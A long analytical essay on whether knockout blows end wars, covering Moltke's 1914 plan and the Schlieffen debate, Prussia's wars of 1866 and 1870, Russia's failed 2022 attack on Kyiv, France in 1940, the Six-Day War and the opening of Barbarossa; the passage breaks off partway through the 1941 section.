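Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff from 1906, intended to send most of the army west, beat France before Russia was ready, and then move the troops east by rail. In May 1914 he told his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, that he hoped to finish with France, or at least be able to shift his main forces, six weeks after operations began. The French had fortified their border with Germany, so he planned to send his strongest armies around it through neutral Belgium.

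Germany began mobilising on 2 August and sent seven of its eight armies west. The invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war on 4 August. The last forts at Liège, which blocked the railways into Belgium, fell on 16 August, and German troops entered Brussels four days later. French attacks in Lorraine and the Ardennes failed, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone. By the end of the month the French and the small British army were retreating.

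The Germans had won these battles without trapping the armies they beat. Their infantry could not overtake an enemy that was retreating towards its own railways and depots. Alexander von Kluck's First Army, on the outer edge of the wheel, marched about 500 kilometres in a month. The Belgians and French had blown up bridges and tunnels, so the nearest working railway stations were more than 100 kilometres behind Kluck's men. By early September more than half the army's lorries had broken down, and men and horses were going hungry. Moltke had also sent two corps to East Prussia, where the Russians had attacked sooner than he expected. Those corps were still on the way when the Germans won the battle of Tannenberg.

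Moltke commanded from Luxembourg, and wireless messages from his right wing could take a day to reach him. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, visited his generals by car and moved divisions by train from Lorraine to Paris. When Kluck turned south-east to catch the retreating French, he passed east of Paris and exposed his flank. A new French army attacked it on 5 and 6 September. Kluck swung west to meet the attack, and this opened a gap of about 40 kilometres between him and the neighbouring Second Army. British and French troops marched into it.

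Moltke had heard little from either army for days, so he sent a staff officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Richard Hentsch, to find out what was happening. On 9 September, the 39th day of mobilisation, the Second Army began to retreat, and Hentsch told Kluck's staff that their army must retreat too. The Allies followed too slowly to exploit the gap. The Germans dug in behind the river Aisne, and the front in the west moved little until 1918.

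Moltke had aimed at the French army and had beaten it without destroying it, so organised resistance continued. The French government had moved to Bordeaux on 2 September, and it kept its authority over the troops and its will to fight. Ten years later Germany had lost the war and Alsace-Lorraine, its emperor had abdicated, and French and Belgian soldiers were occupying the Ruhr.

### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

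For decades the usual explanation was that Moltke had spoiled a brilliant plan by his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen. *The Schlieffen Plan, part 2*, from Connecticut in World War I, traces this view to three officers of the post-war General Staff, Wolfgang Foerster, Hermann von Kuhl and Wilhelm Groener, who blamed Moltke for taking troops from the right wing.

The historian Terence Zuber argues in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* that the plan was never a real war plan. He describes Schlieffen's memorandum as a rough draft that nobody typed until 1911. In August 1914 the original belonged to Schlieffen's daughters, who kept it with the family photographs. By Zuber's count, marching west around Paris would have taken 24 more divisions than Germany had in 1906 and 28 more than it had in 1914. He also says Schlieffen warned twice that an attack east of Paris would stall on the Aisne, the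 Marne or the Seine.

Terence Holmes, Robert Foley, Annika Mombauer and Gerhard Gross have all disputed Zuber's case, some of them at a conference that the German army's historians held in Potsdam in 2004. Gross later published new sources under the title "There Was a Schlieffen Plan", and Holmes contested the claim about missing divisions. According to Connecticut in World War I's *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3*, Mombauer credits Zuber with making historians re-examine old assumptions, but thinks the debate changes very little of what they know about the war's origins.

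The dispute over what Schlieffen intended affects how to explain the defeat. If the staff officers were right, a steadier commander might have taken Paris, but Zuber's account implies that Germany never had enough troops. The state of the right wing in September suggests a third explanation, that extra divisions would not have helped much because the army could barely supply the ones it had. Whatever Schlieffen intended, Moltke's remark to Conrad is good evidence that Moltke, who commanded in 1914, hoped for a decision in about six weeks.

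### The short-war illusion

L. L. Farrar's *The Short-War Illusion* (1973) examines German policy from August to December 1914. German leaders kept seeking a quick victory after the Marne, and attacked again at Ypres in October and November. They were also running short of shells because they had not stocked up for a long war. On 18 November Moltke's successor, Erich von Falkenhayn, told the chancellor that Germany could not beat Britain, France and Russia together and should seek a separate peace with one of them. The war continued until November 1918.

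"Illusion" describes some of them better than others. Moltke's uncle, also called Helmuth von Moltke, had commanded in 1866 and 1870. In 1890 he warned the German parliament that the next war might last seven years or even thirty. The nephew told the emperor before 1914 to expect a long and exhausting struggle. Schlieffen thought a modern economy could not survive one. These men planned for a short war partly because they believed Germany would lose a long one. Planners can understand the odds well and still gamble if every alternative looks worse.

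### Nolan's argument and the wars of 1866 and 1870

In *The Allure of Battle* (2017), Boston University historian Cathal Nolan argues that over several centuries, great powers have rarely won wars against each other through brilliant battles. They have won by mobilising more men, managing material better and outlasting the enemy, which he calls "grinding exhaustion", according to the Modern War Institute's review, *Cathal J. Nolan, The Allure of Battle*. In an interview for Boston University's *The Allure of Battle*, he says one reason is that modern wars draw in whole societies, and once people have lost lives and money they become much less willing to stop.

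Prussia's war against Austria in 1866, which lasted about six weeks, is a difficult case for him. The elder Moltke beat the main Austrian army at Königgrätz on 3 July, and the two governments agreed preliminary terms on 26 July. Emperor Franz Joseph could have defended Vienna, because he still had troops, including an army on its way back from Italy. But Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, asked for little that Austria could not bear to lose. He required Austria to leave German affairs to Berlin but took no Austrian land for Prussia, though Austria did give up Venetia to Prussia's ally Italy. The terms still held ten years later, and in 1879 Austria became Germany's ally. By that test the campaign was a lasting total victory, even though the Prussians never entered Vienna.

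Four years later the elder Moltke won an even more spectacular battle, but it did not bring peace. The French emperor Napoleon III surrendered at Sedan on 2 September 1870 with about 100,000 men. He refused to negotiate for France, saying that was a matter for the government in Paris. Two days later a crowd in Paris helped overthrow that government, and republicans formed a new one that fought on, leaving Bismarck with nobody to make peace with.

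The Germans besieged Paris from 19 September. The interior minister, Léon Gambetta, left the city by balloon and raised new armies in the provinces, while irregular fighters attacked German patrols and railways. This "people's war" failed because the new armies had little training, the last big regular army surrendered at Metz in October, and no other power came to help. Paris was starving when the government signed an armistice on 28 January 1871. Gambetta, who wanted to keep fighting, resigned. The peace terms gave Germany Alsace and part of Lorraine and held until the First World War. This was also a lasting victory, but it took a siege and nearly five months after Sedan.

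Nolan allows for exceptions, and the Washington Times review (2017) notes that some battles did decide small, short wars. The war of 1866 fits that exception poorly, because Austria was a great power and the war had large consequences. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *The Allure of Battle*, Nolan answers that the elder Moltke himself thought his wars resulted from special circumstances that were unlikely to recur. That is a fair answer for 1914, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any quick victory, such as the defeat of France in six weeks in 1940, can be called special.

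His argument is strongest as a claim about coalitions. Austria's German allies in 1866 were weak and France had no allies in 1870, so neither could hope that others would keep fighting if it lost its main army. In 1914 France had Britain and Russia on its side. Prussia's demands in 1866 were also modest enough for Austria to accept without fighting to the end.

### The attempt on Kyiv

Russia's plan for Ukraine in 2022 depended on removing the government before the country could mobilise or anyone abroad could help. The fullest account, *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), draws on captured Russian orders and data from Ukraine's general staff. It was published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Two of its four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions,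 and much of their material is secret, so they ask readers to treat the study as testimony, but they are frank about Ukrainian mistakes.

By their account, Russia planned to invade Ukraine over ten days, then occupy it and be able to annex it by August. Planners expected the population to be apathetic and pro-Russian Ukrainians to speak up once the country's leaders were gone. Special services would murder the executive branch and capture parliament. Friendly members of parliament would then form a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance, and regions that disobeyed would lose electricity, water and money. The Federal Security Service (FSB) had sorted Ukrainians into lists, from those to kill to those ready to collaborate.

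Russia's planners meant to install a government that could order Ukrainians to stop fighting. The Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12 Battle of Kyiv* says they expected to do this within two or three days. *The Battle of Hostomel Airport* (Collins, Kofman and Spencer 2023) puts the goal for taking the capital at three to four days. It also lists earlier Soviet and Russian operations of the same kind that had seized their objectives, including those in Czechoslovakia in 1968, Kabul in 1979 and Crimea in 2014, though the 1994 assault on Grozny had not.

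Russia planned first to take Hostomel airport, about 20 kilometres from the centre of Kyiv, and fly in troops. On the morning of 24 February about 34 helicopters carried 200 to 300 airborne soldiers low along the Dnipro river. Roughly 200 Ukrainian National Guard troops defended the airfield, mostly conscripts and support staff, because their brigade's combat units had gone east. They shot down several helicopters and held out for about two hours, until their ammunition ran low.

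The Russians then held the runway but could not use it. Transport aircraft with reinforcements had already left Russia, but commanders called them back. Collins and colleagues count 18 aircraft and about 1,000 soldiers, while the case study gives 41 and up to 4,000. Nobody outside the Russian command knows whether the commanders were worried about the aircraft, the runway or the men on the ground. That evening Ukrainian troops retook the airfield, cratered the runway with artillery and bombs, and withdrew before the Russian armoured column arrived from Belarus the next day.

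The attack on Ukraine's leaders failed too. Police and intelligence officers had arrested dozens of suspected saboteurs in the week before the invasion, and they hunted down the remaining groups. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv. Ukrainian generals did not surrender when Russian commanders sent them personal messages urging them to do so.

### Why Russia failed to take Kyiv

Russia achieved surprise because Ukraine had put its best forces in the Donbas, in the east, where it expected the main attack. On the road from Belarus the Russians outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1, according to Zabrodskyi and colleagues. But the secrecy that made this possible also left Russia's own troops unprepared. Most units got their orders about a day before the invasion and set off without enough fuel, food or ammunition. Their maps were so old that whole towns were missing, and some soldiers entered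 towns with unloaded weapons.

Russia's opening missile strikes reached about 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 per cent of the mobile ones. Russian columns jammed a few roads, where two Ukrainian artillery brigades shelled them. In Kyiv the army and police handed out about 25,000 rifles. Volunteers helped to blow up a dam, and the flood widened the small Irpin river to more than 400 metres in places.

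Analysts weigh these causes differently. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* stresses poor planning, bad logistics and low readiness. Collins and colleagues attribute the Russians' supply shortages near Kyiv to the Ukrainians, who blew up bridges, flooded rivers and ambushed convoys. Both explanations lead back to the timetable, because an army that expects to win in a few days has little reason to prepare for a fight over its supply roads. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign in the plans that anyone had asked what would happen if a main assumption was wrong.

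They also think that competent troops might have made the plan work, and point to southern Ukraine, where Russia seized Kherson and Melitopol with little fighting and held them against the wishes of many residents. John Spencer, a retired U.S. Army major who studies urban warfare, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Battered Ukraine air field was key to Russian plan* (2022), that an army that takes the capital has won the war, even if it may then face "the greatest insurgency in history". France in 1870 gives reason for doubt, because its government collapsed and another took over the war. Ukraine's strongest brigades were also hundreds of kilometres from Kyiv, under officers who had prepared for this fight for eight years. Losing Kyiv would have done Ukraine enormous damage, but it is unclear whether those officers would have obeyed a parliament that met under Russian guard.

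Russia announced its withdrawal from around Kyiv on 25 March and had left the region by 6 April. Ukraine had stopped the attack mainly with its own weapons, but by then it was running out of heavy ammunition, and from April it depended on Western supplies and training. Russia had counted on winning before foreign help could matter. When the quick attack failed, that help kept Ukraine fighting.

### The war in December 2026

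The war in Ukraine has now lasted longer than the First World War. On 2 December 2026, its 1,743rd day, Russian strikes killed people in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine counter-attacked on several parts of the front, according to the Estonian broadcaster ERR's *Sõja 1743. päev* (2026). Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, which it took in 2014, according to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* (2026). LBC reports that at least 100,000 soldiers and 16,000 civilians have died in the conflict, and puts Russia's losses at 280,000 or more. These figures are uncertain because both sides guard their numbers.

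Talks between Ukraine, Russia and the United States resumed in Abu Dhabi in November after a nine-month pause (Doluda 2026, *Ukraine, Russia, US resume trilateral peace talks in Abu Dhabi*). Later that month Zelensky said he was ready for a ceasefire on the current front line, which he called a "very big compromise" (Culverwell 2026, *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*). On 3 December Hyatt reported that Marco Rubio, the U.S. secretary of state, doubted that Russia was serious but would keep negotiating (Hyatt 2026, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*).

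Russia's opening blow in February 2022 failed to secure its main targets, the government and a working airfield. Organised resistance continued and grew as Ukraine mobilised. Zelensky had the authority to end it but chose not to, and Russia never gained control of the parliament it meant to use in his place. Russia may still hold much of the occupied land at the ten-year mark in February 2032, but most of that land is in the south and east, and Russia took it by ordinary fighting or in places that Ukraine had barely defended.

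## Campaigns that ended organised resistance: France in 1940 and the Six-Day War of 1967

In May and June 1940 Germany beat France in six weeks, which it had failed to do in 1914, and a French government ordered its troops to stop fighting. In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days, and all three governments accepted a ceasefire. These campaigns are the best evidence that a knockout blow can end organised resistance, though neither attacker was at peace for long afterwards.

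### From the Ardennes to the Channel

Britain and France declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, after it invaded Poland, and then did little. Hitler thought delay favoured them. In a memorandum of 9 October, which the Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* examines, he argued that a long war could turn neutral states against Germany, cut off its food and raw materials, and end its superiority in the air. He wanted to attack that autumn, but his generals objected and the weather was bad.

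The German army's first plan put the main attack in central Belgium, where the Allies expected it. On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft came down in Belgium with papers describing the plan. General Erich von Manstein had been arguing for a different plan since the autumn. He wanted one army group to invade the Netherlands and Belgium and draw the best Allied troops towards it, a role HistoryNet compares to a "matador's cloak". Meanwhile most of the tanks would drive through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Belgium and Luxembourg, cross the river Meuse and cut behind the Allies to the English Channel. Hitler adopted the idea in February.

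The two sides had roughly equal numbers of divisions when Germany attacked on 10 May, and the Allies had more guns and tanks. British and French commanders sent their best armies forward into Belgium, as Manstein had hoped. About 41,000 German vehicles moved slowly through the Ardennes on a few narrow roads. According to the Quarterly Review, Allied commanders thought the ground too difficult for tanks. They also planned to use their own tanks in small groups, so they did not imagine that Germany would mass its tanks there.

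On 13 May German aircraft bombed the French positions at Sedan, on the Meuse, for most of the day. Infantry crossed the river in rubber boats that afternoon, and engineers bridged it for tanks overnight. Some French gunners fled that evening after a false report that German tanks were already across. General Heinz Guderian, who commanded the German tanks there, was supposed to secure his position before going further, but he turned most of his force west.

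Three days after the crossing, Winston Churchill flew to Paris to meet the French leaders. According to the Wolfson History Prize's page on Julian Jackson's *The Fall of France*, he asked General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, where the strategic reserve was. "There is none," Gamelin replied. He had sent to the Netherlands the army that could have served as one.

German tanks reached the Channel coast on 20 May and cut off more than a million Allied soldiers to the north. Hitler then halted the tanks short of Dunkirk, the last port the Allies could use, for almost three days. According to official British figures in The New York Review of Books, ships evacuated just over 193,000 British and 122,000 French soldiers from Dunkirk, without their heavy weapons. When the Germans attacked southwards on 5 June, the French had fewer than 70 divisions left to face well over 100. Paris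 fell without a fight on 14 June.

### Planning, gamble or luck

There is little good evidence that France lost because its society was decadent or its soldiers were cowardly, though the speed of the defeat led many people to think so. BookPage reports that most French units fought bravely and puts losses at about 124,000 dead and 200,000 wounded in six weeks, though some later counts of the dead are much lower. According to History News Network's *Misremembering the Fall of France 80 Years Later (Part 2)*, more than two-thirds of the French cabinet were decorated veterans, and by May 1940 French factories were making over 600 modern combat aircraft a month, almost as many as Germany's.

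Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German army historian, argued in a 1995 study, translated as *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, that Germany had no doctrine of *Blitzkrieg* ("lightning war") when the campaign began. MilPub (2010), a military affairs blog, quotes his account of Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, who organised supplies for an armoured division and remembered the thrust through the Ardennes as "ad hoc improvisation" for which nobody had instructions. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), Frieser thinks both armies and their plans were sound, and that the way they carried out those plans decided the campaign.

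In *Strange Victory* (2000), the Harvard historian Ernest May tries to explain how Germany beat France and its allies with weaker forces, even in tanks, in an attack that its own top military leaders thought a gamble at long odds. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Victory* summarises his view of the German army in the late 1930s as "a network of improvisations". According to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, May argues that the Allies misjudged Germany's intentions. The Germans judged the French better. In war games the winter before the attack, the intelligence officer Ulrich Liss played the Allied command and deliberately reacted slowly, as he expected the real one to do.

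The economist Jeffrey Frankel goes further than May. In *Germany's Defeat of France in 1940*, he concludes from May's book that the Germans won by luck, and that trivial events such as the crash in January could easily have gone the other way. He admits that the book's jacket describes it differently.

The Quarterly Review rejects luck as an explanation, arguing that a long run of chances is unlikely to favour only one side. The German army trained its officers to use their own judgement to achieve the commander's aim, so Guderian's disobedience at Sedan came from that training. He had also insisted on radios in German tanks, which most French tanks lacked.

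This is a good reply to Frankel but a weaker one to Frieser. The chances in May 1940 were not independent of one another. Once the French command had lost track of the front, each of its later orders came too late, so one early success can explain much of Germany's later luck. German officers deserve credit for preparing to exploit an opening at Sedan, but they could not ensure that the French would have no reserve behind it. The plan was deliberate, but the generals who had to carry it out thought it was a gamble. Other armies have copied the campaign since, usually without success, according to HistoryNet's review of Lloyd Clark's *Blitzkrieg* (2016).

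### The French government's decision to stop

Defeat in the field did not force France to leave the war. The Dutch commander had surrendered his army in mid-May, but Queen Wilhelmina and her ministers had moved to London and kept Dutch ships and colonies in the fight. France had a powerful fleet, a large empire and an army in North Africa, which Germany could not easily reach across the Mediterranean. Its prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted to continue fighting.

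His main opponent was Maxime Weygand, the 73-year-old general he had chosen to save the country. Weygand replaced Gamelin on 20 May. *Maxime Weygand and the Fall of France* (Bankwitz 1959) follows the struggle between the two men. On 25 May Weygand presented a plan to hold a line along the rivers Somme and Aisne without retreating, and he prepared no position behind it. General René Bertrand, who had served on the staff in North Africa, said after the war that France should never have started that battle without first preparing to fall back there.

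Reynaud understood that if the line broke, he would have to choose between an armistice and fighting on from North Africa. He approved the plan anyway. Bankwitz thinks he feared that an open quarrel with the army would divide the country, and he had nobody to put in Weygand's place. On 11 June Charles de Gaulle, a junior minister and recently promoted general, visited General Charles Huntziger, hoping to find a replacement, but nothing came of it.

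The government left Paris for the Loire valley, and then for Bordeaux. Churchill returned to France and begged its leaders to carry on fighting from North Africa, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works. At cabinet meetings on 12 and 13 June, Weygand asked for an armistice and then demanded one. He added that he would not leave France "even if put in irons". Marshal Philippe Pétain, the deputy prime minister, famous for defending Verdun in 1916, read out a similar declaration. Several ministers changed sides, one of them because his military "chiefs had spoken".

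On 15 June Reynaud suggested that France follow the Dutch example, with the army surrendering and the government going overseas. Weygand refused, because an armistice, which the government would have to sign, would spare the army the disgrace of surrendering on its own. He also said that Reynaud's cabinet had no right to compare itself to the Dutch queen, who represented her nation. Camille Chautemps, a minister, then proposed that they only ask Germany what its terms would be. Hesitant ministers could support this without voting to accept defeat.

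Atkin recounts in *Defeat* that Reynaud resigned the next day and the president appointed Pétain. On 17 June Pétain told the country by radio that the fighting must stop. Hundreds of thousands of French soldiers became prisoners in the following week, many of them because they thought the war was over.

Reynaud later suspected a military plot. Bankwitz finds no evidence of one and thinks Weygand did not need one, because the government could neither dismiss him nor make him obey. Pétain came to power legally, not through an army coup. The president appointed him prime minister, and parliament voted him full powers on 10 July by 569 votes to 80.

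The order to stop fighting therefore reached places that no German soldier had come near. General Auguste Noguès, who commanded in North Africa, protested against the armistice for a week and then complied. A new French government had fought on after the defeat at Sedan in 1870, but the one that took power after the 1940 defeat there wanted peace.

### Life under the armistice

Huntziger signed the armistice on 22 June, and the fighting ended early on 25 June. Under the text reproduced in WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice*, the French government agreed to stop fighting in its colonies and at sea as well as at home. It also agreed to pay for the occupying troops and to tell its officials in the occupied north and west to carry out German regulations. It would forbid its citizens to fight for Germany's enemies, and Germany would treat those who did as insurgents.

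Germany offered France terms it could bear to sign. As the Armistice Museum's *The 1940 Armistice clauses* (2018) describes, the south stayed under French administration, and France kept its empire and its navy. Hitler wanted a French government that would hold the empire for him, since he could not have conquered it himself. He also kept nearly two million prisoners of war as hostages. The armistice allowed him to hold them until a peace treaty, and none followed.

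Pétain's government, based in Vichy, did much to consolidate Germany's victory. In July 1942, for example, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in Paris for deportation. French troops also defended French territory against Germany's enemies, at Dakar in 1940, in Syria in 1941 and in Madagascar in 1942. In this respect Germany gained more from defeating France than from defeating Denmark, whose government had few forces that could help Germany.

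Britain, however, had not agreed to the armistice. The armistice text refers to what Germany would do on the west coast "after ending hostilities with England", which Hitler expected to happen soon. The British did not trust his promise to leave the French fleet alone. Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, reported in a telegram that Britain had told its envoy the terms would put the fleet "entirely at German command". On 3 July British ships attacked French warships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria and killed about 1,300 sailors. Germany then failed to win control of the air over England, which it needed in order to invade.

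### The Free French and the Resistance

On 18 June, de Gaulle urged the French to continue the fight in a broadcast from England (*France signals intention to surrender to the Nazis*, 2010). Few people in France knew who he was. By the end of July he had about 7,000 volunteers, who called themselves the Free French. In August several colonies in central Africa joined him, so organised French resistance never quite disappeared, though for two years it was tiny compared with the army that had stopped fighting.

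Most French officers obeyed Pétain, and when Allied troops landed in Morocco and Algeria in November 1942, French forces fought them for up to three days. The Americans had brought a well-known general, Henri Giraud, to win over the garrison, but its officers ignored him. They obeyed Admiral François Darlan, Pétain's commander-in-chief, who happened to be in Algiers and agreed to order a ceasefire. As in June 1940, the soldiers stopped fighting when a superior they recognised ordered them to.

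Germany responded by occupying southern France and disbanding the small army it had left to Vichy. French sailors at Toulon sank their own ships so that Germany could not take them. According to Times Higher Education's *Overrun but not entirely overruled*, more French people now saw how far Vichy was collaborating and increasingly supported the resistance movement that looked to de Gaulle for leadership. From 1943 Germany demanded compulsory labour in its factories, and thousands of young men hid in hills and forests to avoid it. Some of them joined armed bands called *maquis*.

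The Resistance could not hold ground against German troops. When bands gathered in large numbers in the mountains, at Glières in March 1944 and on the Vercors plateau that July, German forces crushed them. It did more by reporting on coastal defences, helping Allied airmen to escape and cutting railway lines after the Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944. Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, later compared its help to that of 15 divisions. That may have been generous, and 15 divisions would have been useful only alongside the dozens that landed.

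Much of south-western France was freed without Allied troops, but only after landings in Provence threatened to cut the Germans off and they began to withdraw. In Paris the Resistance rose on 19 August 1944 and controlled parts of the city, but needed French and American divisions to finish the fight six days later. The Resistance therefore did little to break German control before the landings. It mattered more politically, because its committees accepted de Gaulle's authority, which helped him take over the administration before the Allies could set up their own.

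Most of the French regulars who returned to France in 1944 had assembled in North Africa, the base Weygand had dismissed. France might still have been unable to hold North Africa in 1940, since Spain might have let German troops through and the colonies had few factories. But Germany had no fleet able to protect a large sea crossing, and because of the armistice it never had to attempt one.

The German attack of May 1940 defeated the Allied armies it targeted in the north, though a third of a million men escaped. Almost all organised French resistance stopped within about six weeks, on the orders of a government that most French people accepted. Outside powers later defeated the German occupiers, as they did in Denmark, and in 1950 French troops were occupying part of western Germany.

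### The air strike of 5 June 1967

In May 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved troops into the Sinai desert on Israel's border, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Jordan and Syria were his allies. Nasser's senior commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, had a plan, code-named Dawn, to bomb Israel's airfields before an armoured attack. Nasser rejected it because he did not want Egypt to strike first.

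Israel struck first. It had 250 to 300 combat aircraft against Egypt's 420 or so, and had spent years preparing to destroy Egypt's air force on the ground. At 07:45 on 5 June 1967 it sent nearly all its jets to attack, keeping about a dozen back to defend its cities. The pilots flew low to avoid radar, and many approached from the Mediterranean. Egypt's dawn patrols had landed and its officers were on their way to work.

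The pilots dropped bombs designed to break up runways, which trapped the aircraft on the ground, and then destroyed the aircraft with cannon fire. Ground crews refuelled and rearmed returning jets in under ten minutes, so each jet could fly several missions that day. By late morning Egypt had lost roughly 300 aircraft. Jordanian and Syrian aircraft attacked Israel around midday, and the Israelis bombed their bases too. Estimates of Arab aircraft losses over the whole war range from about 370 to 450, and of Israeli losses from 36 to 48.

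Israeli ground forces entered Sinai the same morning and broke through the Egyptian positions near the border in about a day. Egypt had almost no aircraft to cover its troops. On 6 June Amer ordered a general retreat without a plan for carrying it out. Israeli aircraft and tanks caught the retreating soldiers at the desert passes, where they abandoned their vehicles, and thousands died trying to reach the Suez Canal. Egypt lost between 9,800 and 15,000 men, killed or missing.

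Jordan's King Hussein had put his army under an Egyptian general, and on the first morning Egypt told him that it was winning. His army then shelled Israeli Jerusalem. Israel took the eastern half of the city and the rest of the West Bank by 7 June. On 9 June it attacked the Golan Heights, from which Syrian guns had shelled Israeli villages, and by 10 June it had captured the heights. Israel lost fewer than 1,000 soldiers in the war.

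Jordan accepted a ceasefire on 7 June and Egypt on 8 June. Fighting on the Syrian front ended on 10 June, when the Soviet Union was threatening to intervene. The United Nations Security Council had called for the ceasefires, so the Arab governments could agree to stop without negotiating with Israel or recognising it. Nasser announced his resignation on 9 June but withdrew it the next day after huge crowds demanded that he stay. Israel had destroyed his army, but his government remained in power and could build another.

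### From Khartoum to the peace of 1979

The ceasefire with Egypt held for about three weeks. On 1 July Egyptian commandos fought Israeli troops at the northern end of the canal, and in October Egyptian missile boats sank an Israeli destroyer.

Israel's cabinet had voted secretly on 19 June to return Sinai and the Golan in exchange for peace, with conditions. Historians disagree about whether the offer ever reached Cairo and Damascus. Arab leaders met in Khartoum, Sudan, at the end of August and resolved not to make peace with Israel, recognise it or negotiate with it. Some historians read the resolution as less hostile than it sounds, since the leaders also agreed to seek an Israeli withdrawal through diplomacy, and the oil states promised money to Egypt and Jordan.

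From March 1969 Nasser fought what he called a war of attrition, in which Egyptian guns shelled Israeli positions along the canal to inflict enough losses that Israel would give up Sinai. Israel sent in its air force that July. Operation Boxer killed about 300 Egyptians in eight days, while Israel lost two aircraft, but the Egyptians kept firing. After Israel began to bomb deep inside Egypt in 1970, the Soviet Union sent missile crews and fighter pilots to defend Egypt. The two sides accepted another ceasefire in August 1970, with the front line where it had been at the end of the 1967 war.

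On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria made a surprise attack on Israel. Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, planned to cross the canal, hold a strip of Sinai under the cover of his missiles, and force Israel and the United States to negotiate. He did not plan to destroy Israel's army. The crossing succeeded. On 7 October the Israeli air force started a large operation against Egypt's missile batteries, but called it off after the first wave to help the troops on the Golan. It had wrecked Egypt's air force in a morning in 1967, but Egypt had since put its aircraft in concrete shelters, and many of its missile launchers were mobile. Israel recovered, crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army before the ceasefire, but more than 2,500 Israelis died.

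Sadat visited Jerusalem in November 1977, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979. Israel returned the whole of Sinai by April 1982. Jordan signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1994.

### Whether a victory over armies counts

Israel's air strike hit its target more completely than almost any other blow in these cases. Organised resistance stopped within six days because Nasser, Hussein and the Syrian leaders each had the authority to stop it. Ten years later, in June 1977, Israel still held the West Bank, Gaza, the Golan and most of Sinai. But it had no peace with Egypt, Jordan or Syria and had fought Egypt and Syria again, so the result does not meet the test of a lasting total victory.

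This test is arguably unfair to Israel, which never tried to conquer Egypt or overthrow Nasser. Israel wanted to remove the threat on its borders and reopen the straits, and it did both for some years. It came close to a lasting success with Jordan, which never again opened a front against Israel from its own territory. These limited aims are a good reason not to call the war a failure. They also make it a poor precedent for total victory, because Israel left its enemies with their governments, most of their people and a superpower willing to replace their weapons.

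The ceasefires also did not bind Palestinian armed groups, because no government that had accepted one could speak for them. The groups raided Israel from Jordan until Hussein's army drove them out in 1970 and 1971. The war had brought about a million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza under Israeli rule, and a mass uprising began there in December 1987.

A limited victory can last, as Prussia's over Austria did after 1866, but Bismarck had signed a peace treaty and taken no Austrian land for Prussia. After the 1967 war, Israel held Egyptian land and had only a ceasefire. Historians still argue about whether the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel owed more to the 1967 war, which gave Israel land to return, or to the 1973 war, which let Sadat negotiate without seeming to surrender. The treaty probably needed both, in which case Israel's victory in 1967 was only part of what brought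 peace 12 years later.

### What the two campaigns shared

In France and the Arab states, the governments survived the attack, could still reach their troops and chose to stop fighting. Neither attacker had set out to kill the opposing leaders. If German bombers had killed the French cabinet on the road to Bordeaux, Pétain and Weygand might also have died, and officers like Noguès would have had to decide for themselves whether to fight on. Israel, too, had a better chance of ending the fighting on 8 June 1967 with Nasser alive than with him dead and several rivals to succeed him.

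Both campaigns covered short distances. Sedan is about 250 kilometres from the Channel, and Sinai is about 200 kilometres across. Israeli jets could reach most of their targets and return in time to attack again. Short distances had not been enough for Kluck's exhausted infantry in 1914. In 1940 most German soldiers still walked, but ten armoured divisions drove ahead of them and cut off the Allies before they could move troops to block the advance.

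Each loser could also accept the attacker's terms without being destroyed. Pétain kept a government, a fleet and an empire, and the Arab leaders only had to stop fighting. Attackers who want more give the other side a reason to keep fighting, and Hitler wanted far more when he invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

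## Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941

On 22 June 1941, Germany and its allies invaded the Soviet Union with about three and a half million soldiers. Within days they had crippled the Soviet air force near the border, and by the end of the year the Red Army had lost more than four million men. The invasion was the largest surprise attack in these cases, and few others went so well at first, but the Soviet Union kept fighting.

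### The plan for one blow

Hitler (1940), in *Directive No. 21*, told the armed forces to be ready "to crush Soviet Russia in a quick campaign", even before the war with Britain was over. Under the plan, code-named Barbarossa, tanks would drive deep into western Russia so that Germany could destroy the Soviet armies there before they retreated into the interior. The troops would then advance to a line from the river Volga to Archangel in the far north, from which aircraft could bomb any industry left in the Urals.

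Germany did not plan to occupy the whole country, so success depended on what the Soviet government did after it lost its army. The generals thought the state was so rotten that one good blow would bring it down, according to *Rejecting Catastrophe*, Megargee's study of the German high command in 1941. They meant to destroy the Soviet armies west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers. German intelligence reported that the Soviets lacked the reserves to replace them, so the German army would then only have to occupy territory. The generals allowed 11 to 14 weeks for the campaign, including three to rest and resupply.

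Megargee thinks only racism can explain why the German generals expected Stalin's regime to collapse, since they served a dictatorship themselves and did not think it weak. They had better reasons to expect victory in battle. Stalin had dismissed, jailed or killed tens of thousands of his officers, the Red Army had at first done badly against Finland, and Germany had just beaten France in six weeks.

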